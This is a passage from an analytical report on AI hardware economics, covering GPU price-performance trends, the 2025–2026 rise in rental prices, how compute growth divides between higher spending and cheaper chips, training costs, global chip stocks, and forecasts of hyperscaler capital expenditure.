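| Nordhaus | Computers | 1945–1980 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1980–2006 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 3 to 5 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
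| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips as bought, adjusted for bit width | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last row does not show that progress has sped up. Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch AI's rate is 45% a year, not far from the 41% a year, also unadjusted, that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years. The three years also include only one big change of hardware. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched from the H100 and related chips to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The slope of a line fitted to a nearly flat stretch followed by a jump depends on where the data end. Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year.

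American export controls contributed to the slow growth in computation per dollar between early 2023 and mid-2024. Nvidia sold Chinese customers a slowed-down chip, the H20, which provided about a third as much computation per dollar as an H100. Excluding the H20 from Epoch AI's quarterly figures raises growth over that period from about 5% to 12% a year.

Much of the jump comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300, which took more than half of all spending in the last quarter, scores 2.33 times as high as an H100 per dollar. Epoch AI rates it at about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, and only its 4-bit speed is high enough to produce that ratio. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the closely related B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, instead of the usual two times. For a job that needs 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 would score only about 1.5 times as high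 as an H100 per dollar. Using that figure for the final quarter lowers the growth rate over the whole period from 40% to about 30% a year.

Epoch AI warns about how it prices chips. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its prices include a large profit margin. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e therefore offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If Google charged an outside buyer two and a half times its own cost, the v6e would offer about the same performance per dollar as a GB300.

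This pricing rule raises the average but lowers its growth rate. If we count only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists by name, the average at the end of 2025 is about 8% lower, but growth from the first quarter to the last is 46% a year instead of 40%. TPUs and other chips made up a larger share of spending in early 2023, so the rule raises the average more at the start of the series than at the end.

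Epoch AI also uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100 and H200, so nearly all of the measured gain comes from buyers moving to newer models. If a shortage raised the price of a chip already on sale, the series would not show the increase. The series also stops at the end of 2025, just before rental prices rose sharply.

### The rise in rents

In October 2025, the usual forecast was that GPU rental prices would soon fall sharply. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that Cast AI, a cloud software company, predicted this would happen within a few quarters. Prices had already fallen a long way, and Cast AI had found an H100 rental that cost 88% less in September 2025 than in January 2024.

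Rents rose instead. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour that same October to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that knows the market well, surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. It also has an interest in the market, because it sells data on it and helps arrange some of the deals.

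A customer on the March contract got 28% fewer operations per dollar than one on the October contract. At the hardware trend of 49% growth a year, the customer would have got 18% more after those five months. An estimate based on that trend of how much computing a budget could rent in March would have been too high by a factor of 1.6.

Other data show the rise continuing. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the data company Silicon Data, puts the H100's rent at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 in August. Rents tracked by another data company, Ornn, rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Accountants often assume that a chip loses a sixth of its original value each year for six years.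 Rents for the chips in Ornn's data were 9% to 143% above what that rule implied.

Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 then fell 10% in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that this was the first monthly fall it had seen for many contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs and wants to rent more, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for jobs that don't need a fast network, and were rising significantly for large, well-connected blocks. SpaceX also seems to have cut its own prices for small customers, from about $15 an hour per Blackwell chip to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

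### How rents rise while hardware improves

The hardware trend describes what new chips cost to buy, while rents depend on how many chips are running and how much demand there is for them. Manufacturers need many months to make more chips, and data centres take even longer to build. When demand jumps before new supply arrives, customers bid up the rent on existing machines.

SemiAnalysis attributes the demand partly to freely downloadable models, which became popular in late 2025, and to image and video generators, which used a lot of computing power. The most visible new demand came from AI agents, especially programming agents, which run for long periods and use far more tokens than a chat does. By March 2026 customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 on a contract of any length, and they had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

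Supply got worse at the same time. Memory chip prices rose sharply in January, with some types heading for four or five times the previous year's level. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new data centres. A chip can therefore offer more speed per dollar than its predecessor while the server around it becomes more expensive.

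New chips normally lower the rental price of old ones, because customers won't pay more for an old chip than for a new one that does the same work. This happens only if customers can get the new chips. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its hourly prices on 1 October 2026 from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. A B200 has about 2.3 times the 16-bit peak speed of an H100 and now costs 1.9 times as much to rent, so it is slightly cheaper per operation. Because both chips were scarce, the B200 did not push down the H100's price.

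Better software also keeps the rental price of old chips higher than it would otherwise be. An H100 does the same number of operations per hour as it did in 2022, but a 2026 model can do more valuable work with them, so customers will pay more for each hour.

Rents will not necessarily keep rising. At $1.70 an hour, the owner in the earlier example recovers all costs and earns 10% on the investment, so most of any rent above that is extra profit from having chips during a shortage. High profits encourage companies to build more capacity. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* forecasts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents for older chips would fall towards the cost of running them. Techzine's example shows how unreliable such forecasts are, but RenewEconomy is right about the lower limit, because an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep renting it out as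 long as the rent covers power and upkeep.

### Why price indices disagree

Silicon Data and Ornn track chip rental prices but disagree on which chip's price has risen most. In Silicon Data's figures, the H100's price rose by about half between January and August 2026 and the B200's by 10% to 20%. In Ornn's figures, which run to October, the B200's price more than doubled and the H100's rose by a third. Trackers differ just as widely on the price at a given time. finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price fell from $6.11 an hour on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, while other trackers showed prices between $2.12 and $3.93 in mid-June.

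Much of the disagreement comes from the type of rental. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. Spot or interruptible customers pay less, but the provider can take the chip back. Contract customers commit for months or years. SemiAnalysis argues that most spending goes to contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices, while many indices collect on-demand and spot prices from public websites.

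Advertised prices can also hide changes in the market. Providers tend to keep their on-demand prices fixed for a long time and let the number of idle chips vary. The price stays flat while demand grows, then jumps, as Nebius's did in October. A provider that has sold out may still advertise a low price that no new customer can get.

A price per hour also doesn't reflect how long the job takes. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* gives an example with 100 GPUs at $4 an hour each. A job that takes 100 hours costs $40,000. If a competitor charges 10% less but the same job takes 120 hours there, the bill is $43,200. A slow network can easily delay a large training run that much, so customers pay extra for a good one.

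S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing them for GPUs in late 2026. Its 16 daily prices cover on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips, in dollars per hour and dollars per million tokens of output. Fixed definitions should make price changes easier to follow over time, but the prices cover only publicly available services, and the leading AI companies mostly use long private contracts.

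Indices of purchase prices differ for similar reasons. Nordhaus noted that a $218 processor went into an $809 personal computer in 2005, and that disks and other parts had probably not fallen in price as fast as the processor. Price indices for whole computers therefore fell more slowly than his price for computation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price and measures speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Another Epoch AI series divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and corrects for inflation with an index of producer prices for the data industry, whereas Epoch's August study used consumer prices.

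### The price of a TPU v3 pod's speed

When Google began renting out TPU v3 in 2018, it listed a four-chip device at $8 an hour, or $2 per chip. At that rate the 1,024 chips of a full pod, with a peak of 126 petaFLOP/s, cost

1,024 × $2 = $2,048 an hour

The H100 peaks at 0.989 petaFLOP/s in the same 16-bit format, so matching the pod takes about 127 of them. They come in servers of eight, so a customer would rent 128. At Nebius's on-demand price since October 2026, that costs

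128 × $4.50 = $576 an hour

The price of the pod's peak speed has therefore fallen by a factor of 3.6 in eight years, so a dollar rents 17% more speed each year. Consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over the same period, so the gain after inflation is about 21% a year. If the speed a dollar rents had grown by the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for purchases, the price would have fallen by a factor of about 16.

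The answer changes a lot with the price one chooses for the H100:

| H100 price | Per chip-hour | 128 chips per hour | Fall from $2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $218 | 9.4× |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $301 | 6.8× |
| Nebius on demand, until September 2026 | $3.85 | $493 | 4.2× |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $576 | 3.6× |

The first two rows overstate the fall because they compare a discounted contract with an on-demand price from 2018. The last row is the fairest comparison of what a customer without a contract would pay, but it reflects prices during a shortage. Using a newer chip lowers the price only a little. Matching the pod takes 56 B200s, which cost $476 an hour at Nebius. The pod cost 4.3 times as much.

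The factor of 3.6 also depends on the starting chip. Google's TPUs were cheap for their time. Its cloud service charged at least 1.6 times as much for Nvidia's V100 as for a TPU v3, though the two had about the same peak speed. Starting from the V100 would raise the factor to nearly 6.

For a real training run, the saving also depends on utilisation. Google trained LaMDA on a full pod's worth of chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% of peak. At the list price, that would have cost an outside customer $2.8 million. H100s would need about 285,000 chip-hours for the same 3.55 × 10^23 operations if they ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. At $4.50 an hour, that would cost $1.3 million, only 2.2 times less than in 2018. A one-year contract at the March 2026 price would reduce the cost to about $670,000, and a developer could also lower it by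 training partly in 8-bit arithmetic.

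## Separating cheaper computation from higher spending

Training compute has grown much faster than hardware prices have fallen. Forecasters need to know how much of the growth came from lower prices and how much from higher spending, because prices and spending may not keep changing at their past rates.

### Dollars and operations per dollar

The simplest breakdown is

compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

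On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

That is very close to the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for training compute, and well inside its interval of 4× to 6×. Comparing logarithms, as with the TPU pods, gives the share that came from spending:

ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 / 1.65 ≈ 76%

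Higher spending therefore accounted for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for about a quarter. With flat budgets, compute would have grown about 7-fold over five years instead of more than 3,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that sustaining the trend in compute takes exponentially more capital.

The match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck. The dashboard measures compute since 2020 and performance per dollar since 2023, and gives no period for costs. The interval for compute is so wide that any growth in performance per dollar between 1.14× and 1.71× a year would have passed the test. The 33% a year that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for 2006 to 2021 would give 4.7×, which is also within the interval.

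The definitions don't quite match either. The price series covers all AI chips sold, including those for inference, and counts only the purchase price. It also adjusts for bit width, which a training-compute estimate does not. The two sides of the equation also share data, because analysts often estimate both a run's cost and its compute from the same number of chip-hours. If that number is wrong, the error affects both sides and the equation still balances.

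A better test uses the hardware itself. Epoch AI collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore grew 1.25× a year, and higher spending again accounted for 76% of the growth in performance.

### Chips, speed, time and utilisation

The second breakdown describes the training run physically:

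compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the first three factors, using models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
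| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, below the 4.17× measured directly for training compute. The gap comes mostly from missing data, since developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the training time for another. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year. Only 22 models had utilisation estimates. Their utilisation grew by about 1.1× a year, with an interval that includes no change, so the analysts left it out.

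The supercomputer data also fit this breakdown. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41×, which multiply to about 2.4×, close to the 2.5× annual growth in the performance of the leading machines. Training compute grew faster than that because developers also ran each training job for longer. The estimate for training time is less certain, and a separate Epoch AI fit for language models since 2020 gives growth of 1.4× a year.

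The two breakdowns are easy to mix up. Speed per chip grew 1.41× a year, but faster chips usually cost more, so not all of that growth made computation cheaper. If prices rose 15% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, performance per dollar grew only 1.41 / 1.15 ≈ 1.23× a year, and buyers paid for the rest of the gain in speed through higher prices. A forecaster who multiplies growth in spending by growth in speed per chip ignores the higher price, and one who multiplies growth in speed per chip by growth in performance per dollar counts the same improvement twice.

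### What a training run costs

Cottier and colleagues made the most detailed estimates of training costs in 2024, for 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. Developers normally keep their chips after a run ends, so charging the whole purchase to one model would be misleading. The researchers amortized it instead, meaning that they charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it:

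cost of hardware = value at the start × (hours used / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.14 is the yearly improvement in chips' price-performance in orders of magnitude, or about 38%, and the researchers assumed that old hardware loses value at the same rate. The previous section's example of an H100 with its share of a server and network, bought for $38,000, would lose

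$38,000 × 0.14 × ln 10 / 8,760 ≈ $1.40 an hour

Electricity adds about 10 cents. The figures for most of Google's models are the least certain, because Google doesn't sell its TPUs at a list price and the researchers had to estimate what the chips cost to make.

By this method, the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×), or about 3× a year excluding models trained on TPUs. The researchers also estimated costs by multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices. These estimates were about twice as high on average, because cloud customers also pay for the provider's profit, but they grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year.

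The most expensive runs they found were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Buying the hardware used for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, 20 times as much as the run. The run cost only $40 million because the company had other uses for the hardware, but a new competitor would have had to raise something closer to the full $800 million.

On average, chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy roughly a tenth. For four models, the researchers also counted experiments and staff. Staff pay, including company shares, was 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Growth in "training cost" therefore usually refers to what developers pay for machines and excludes what they pay staff.

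Extending the trend, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 gives a rough check on the way there. Epoch AI put that run at 246 million H100-hours, so if the chips were new,

246 million × $1.50 ≈ $370 million

If they were a year old, the figure falls to about $270 million. Depending on the estimate, costs grew between 2.3× and 2.6× a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to July 2025. That fits the 2.4× trend well and is clearly below the newer dashboard's 3.5×, which would have put Grok 4 at about $740 million. But GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the 2024 data, and measuring from a record makes later growth look slow.

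Epoch AI found that the compute of the ten largest models grew 4.2× a year between 2018 and 2024. If costs grew at the lower rate of 2.4× a year, each dollar bought 1.75 times as many operations as the year before, and higher spending accounted for only 61% of the growth. That gain per dollar is high for hardware alone, but Cottier and colleagues measured hardware progress in 32-bit arithmetic, and developers in those years also gained from shorter number formats.

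These costs cover chips, servers, networks and electricity, but not data-centre construction. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

### What the developers spend

Company accounts give newer figures than the estimates for single models, but they mix training with experiments and inference. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI converted it into H100-equivalents:

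| End of year | Capacity (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 0.9 million |

Power grew about 3× a year and computing capacity about 4×. Measured in logarithms, as before, four fifths of the growth in capacity came from bigger sites and one fifth from chips that do more per watt. The conversion relies on assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, so the last column is as much a guess about the mix of chips as a measurement.

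Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which is roughly consistent with an average of about a million H100-equivalents over the year. That many would provide 8.8 billion hours of computing, at about $1.80 an hour, close to the $1.70 an hour that an H100 cost on a one-year contract that October. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much.

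Anthropic's spending has grown faster, from a smaller base. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter figure is higher than the $8.95 billion that Tom's Hardware found in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which was 3.8 times the amount for the first half of 2025.

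Higher prices explain some of that jump. Demand for Anthropic's models has exceeded the capacity it booked in advance, so it has been renting more at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended*, by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026), interprets the company's stock-market filing as showing $5.0 billion of this costlier short-term compute for the quarter. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* illustrates the premium with Google, which reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price.

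Suppose Anthropic's short-term compute also costs twice as much per operation as the rest. Its $10 billion then buys only what $7.5 billion would have bought at the ordinary price. If it paid no such premium a year earlier, 4× growth in spending is only 3× growth at constant prices. In terms of the first breakdown, operations per dollar fell, which reduced compute growth. A forecaster who multiplied the 4× growth in spending by the usual 1.49× would predict that Anthropic's compute grew 6-fold. That is about twice the true figure if better chips only offset higher rents on the rest of its compute.

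### The world's supply of chips

A developer can also increase its computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so the total supply matters too. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* signs of a further slowdown since then, but these are not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

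Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49× gain in performance per dollar leaves about 1.7× a year for spending on chips. That agrees well with the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI put at 70% growth a year. The four estimates so far compare as follows:

| What grew | Compute per year | Spending per year | Operations or speed per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, newest rates | 5.2× | 3.5× | 1.49× | 76% |
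| Frontier training runs, 2024 cost estimates | 4.2× | 2.4× | 1.75× | 61% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2× | 1.25× | 76% |
| All AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.49× | 57% |

Higher spending contributed more than cheaper hardware in every row, though only slightly more for the industry as a whole. Frontier developers raised their budgets faster than everyone else.

Capital expenditure has since grown faster. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before. That total includes land and buildings that companies pay for long before they install any chips, and in 2026 it also included much more expensive memory, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 2.18× growth in spending by 1.49 and expect chip sales to grow 3.2×.

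Each quarter's sales add to the stock of chips already in the world. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases this count on peak 8-bit speed and on sales figures that analysts estimate from company accounts and press reports. Most of the individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way. The total includes chips that owners have since retired, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old.

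An earlier estimate by Epoch AI had the stock growing about 3.3× a year from 2022. It grew about 3× in 2025 and 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. This slowdown is expected, because when sales grow by a constant factor each year, their running total eventually grows by the same factor. The stock's growth has therefore been falling towards 2.5× a year as the boom of 2023 recedes.

Not all of those 20 million were running at the end of 2025, because a delivered chip still has to go into a working data centre. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Epoch AI estimates how many the five best-supplied developers were using:

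| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The share is this low mainly because Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, use much of it for other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use large models to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics.

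The share is probably under half, but with a two-quarter delay, the same 6.1 million chips would be 51% of the 12 million in operation. The figures also exclude the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add about a quarter to each developer's total. The ranking is also out of date, because in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who now adds up SpaceXAI's data centres and Anthropic's contracts will count those chips twice.

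### Why peak speed misstates inference capacity

All these totals use peak speed, which is a tolerable measure of capacity for training but a poor one for running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6×, while their capacity for running agents grew 4.6× (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×).

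The second figure comes from the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to account for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the work, describes the test case as an agent that has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in memory and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request.

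Memory matters so much here because the chips must read the stored context, as well as the weights, for each new token. They can read the weights once and use them for every conversation in progress, so serving many conversations together is far more efficient. Memory limits how many they can serve together, because each conversation's stored context has to fit. If a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, the weights fill 800, and each conversation needs 10, there is room for 20 conversations. With 1.5 times the memory, there is room for 70, or 3.5 times as many, even if the arithmetic units are no faster.

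Measurements on real systems show gains of this kind. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 is up to 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much, so it should do at most 1.25 times as much inference per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that it did up to 2.31 times as much when running a large DeepSeek model, because its extra memory allowed the model to be divided among the chips more efficiently. That is the best case from one model, so typical gains are probably smaller.

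By Li's index, one GB300 has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak speed in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents. However, the index is calculated from specifications, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. The GB300 and the closely related B300 supply 47% of the calculated total. If both reach only half of their predicted throughput in all uses while other chips perform as predicted, growth over the year drops from 4.6× to about 3.5×.

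This is the one case where better hardware seems to have contributed more than spending. If spending on chips grew 1.7× over the year, it accounted for ln 1.7 / ln 4.6, or about 35%, of the growth in inference capacity, or 42% if capacity grew by the lower figure of 3.5×. The year was unusual because it included the change from the H200's generation to Blackwell. In the index, the next step, from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200, is about 2.2× per chip instead of 8×, so developers would have to buy many more chips to keep inference capacity growing at the same pace.

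## Judging how long the growth can last

Training compute cannot grow 5× a year indefinitely, because most of the growth comes from spending, and spending would eventually exceed the world's income. To date a limit, let x be the ratio of the limit to today's value and g the yearly growth factor:

years until the limit = ln x / ln g

If computing power grows 5× a year, it reaches a limit ten times as high only 1.4 years later. Even a rough estimate of a limit therefore gives a usable date, as long as growth continues at the assumed rate. Past forecasts went wrong mostly because they assumed the wrong rate.

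### Two early forecasts

Two months after OpenAI published its trend in 2018, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long it could continue before the largest training runs became unaffordable. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest run grew tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and the most a government would spend at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project. Costs could therefore rise tenfold 4.3 times, which would take five to six years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion could keep up for about four years. Special hardware a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, so he set the outer limit for the trend at ten years.

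His formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, as the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this makes the government's date four to six months earlier.

Carey also asked what the trend would pass before the money ran out. A middling estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain is 10^18 operations per second, so simulating one for an 18-year childhood takes

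10^18 FLOP/s × 5.7 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

He expected the trend to get there by about the end of 2021. Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly did in July 2025, three and a half years late. His next milestone was simulating a brain for 300 years, roughly the time AlphaGo Zero's practice games would take at an hour each. This simulation would need 9 × 10^27 FLOP, 18 times as much as Grok 4 used. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP, and he was right to put that decades away. These milestones are very rough, because estimates for the brain run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and matching an adult's abilities also requires a way of learning as efficient as a human's.

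Lohn and Musser (2022), in a paper also called *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with rental prices for TPU v3. On OpenAI's trend line, the largest model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than American GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. They also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and that ten times as many chips would delay that by just a year.

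They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken. It had broken by 2020, when GPT-3 was far below the trend line. They were less accurate about what would come next. They argued that traffic between chips was perhaps the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips. The largest model they discussed used 4,480 chips. By September 2024 the Colossus 1 site had 100,000 H100s, and Grok 4 later used 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3.

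Both forecasts correctly showed that tenfold growth a year was unaffordable, but it ended for other reasons. On Carey's line, the largest training run would have cost tens of billions of dollars by the time GPT-4 came out in 2023, but GPT-4's run cost about $40 million. A spending limit shows the latest date at which a trend can end, but not whether it will end sooner or how fast compute will grow afterwards.

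Carey's calculation gives a later date with current numbers. The previous section's estimate for Grok 4 was about $370 million, and 1% of American GDP is now about $330 billion. If training costs grow 3.5× a year, they reach that level in

ln(330 / 0.37) / ln 3.5 ≈ 5.4 years

from July 2025, or at the end of 2030. At 2.4× a year, the date is 2033.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the financial limit depends mainly on these five companies. Their capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that their combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's had already done so by then. If the trends continue, Alphabet (Google's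 parent) will reach that point in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028.

The companies can stay profitable after that point, because they spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts. But to keep raising their spending they have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares, so lenders and investors influence how fast compute grows.

Forecasters expect spending to keep rising, but more slowly. UDN's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* reports Goldman Sachs's projections for the five companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the average of analysts' forecasts, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives figures from the research firm TrendForce that include four Chinese companies.

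| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in UDN | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion (+54%) | $1.4 trillion (+12%) |
| Analysts' consensus, in Vanguard | $0.78 trillion | $1.1 trillion (+42%) | $1.2 trillion (+9%) |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | $0.96 trillion | over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | – |

If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, Goldman's figures imply that purchases of compute will grow 2.3× in 2027 and 1.7× in 2028. The consensus forecast is that spending then stays roughly flat until 2030.

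There are good reasons to expect at least this much of a slowdown. Goldman estimates that the companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next five years to break even, which is more than they earn now. In June 2026, Goldman found that only 2% of companies had quantified how much AI productivity gains added to their earnings (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Borrowing is also getting more expensive. Most of the economists cited in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* expect American interest rates to rise two or three times in the next four months. JPMorgan's economists still predict only a "benign moderation" in AI spending, while Bank of America's warn that a bust could raise the risk of recession.

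However, these forecasts have a poor record. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their estimates of 2027 spending by an average of 183%, compared with a normal revision of 33%. Customers are also spending more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Cloud revenue at four of the big companies grew 48% in the second quarter, and three of them reported $1.7 trillion in unfilled orders. In May, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* said demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

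Past investment booms also suggest that AI investment has some room to grow. Goldman Sachs expects it to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5%. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports a different Goldman measure, which puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or nearly 4% of the economy.

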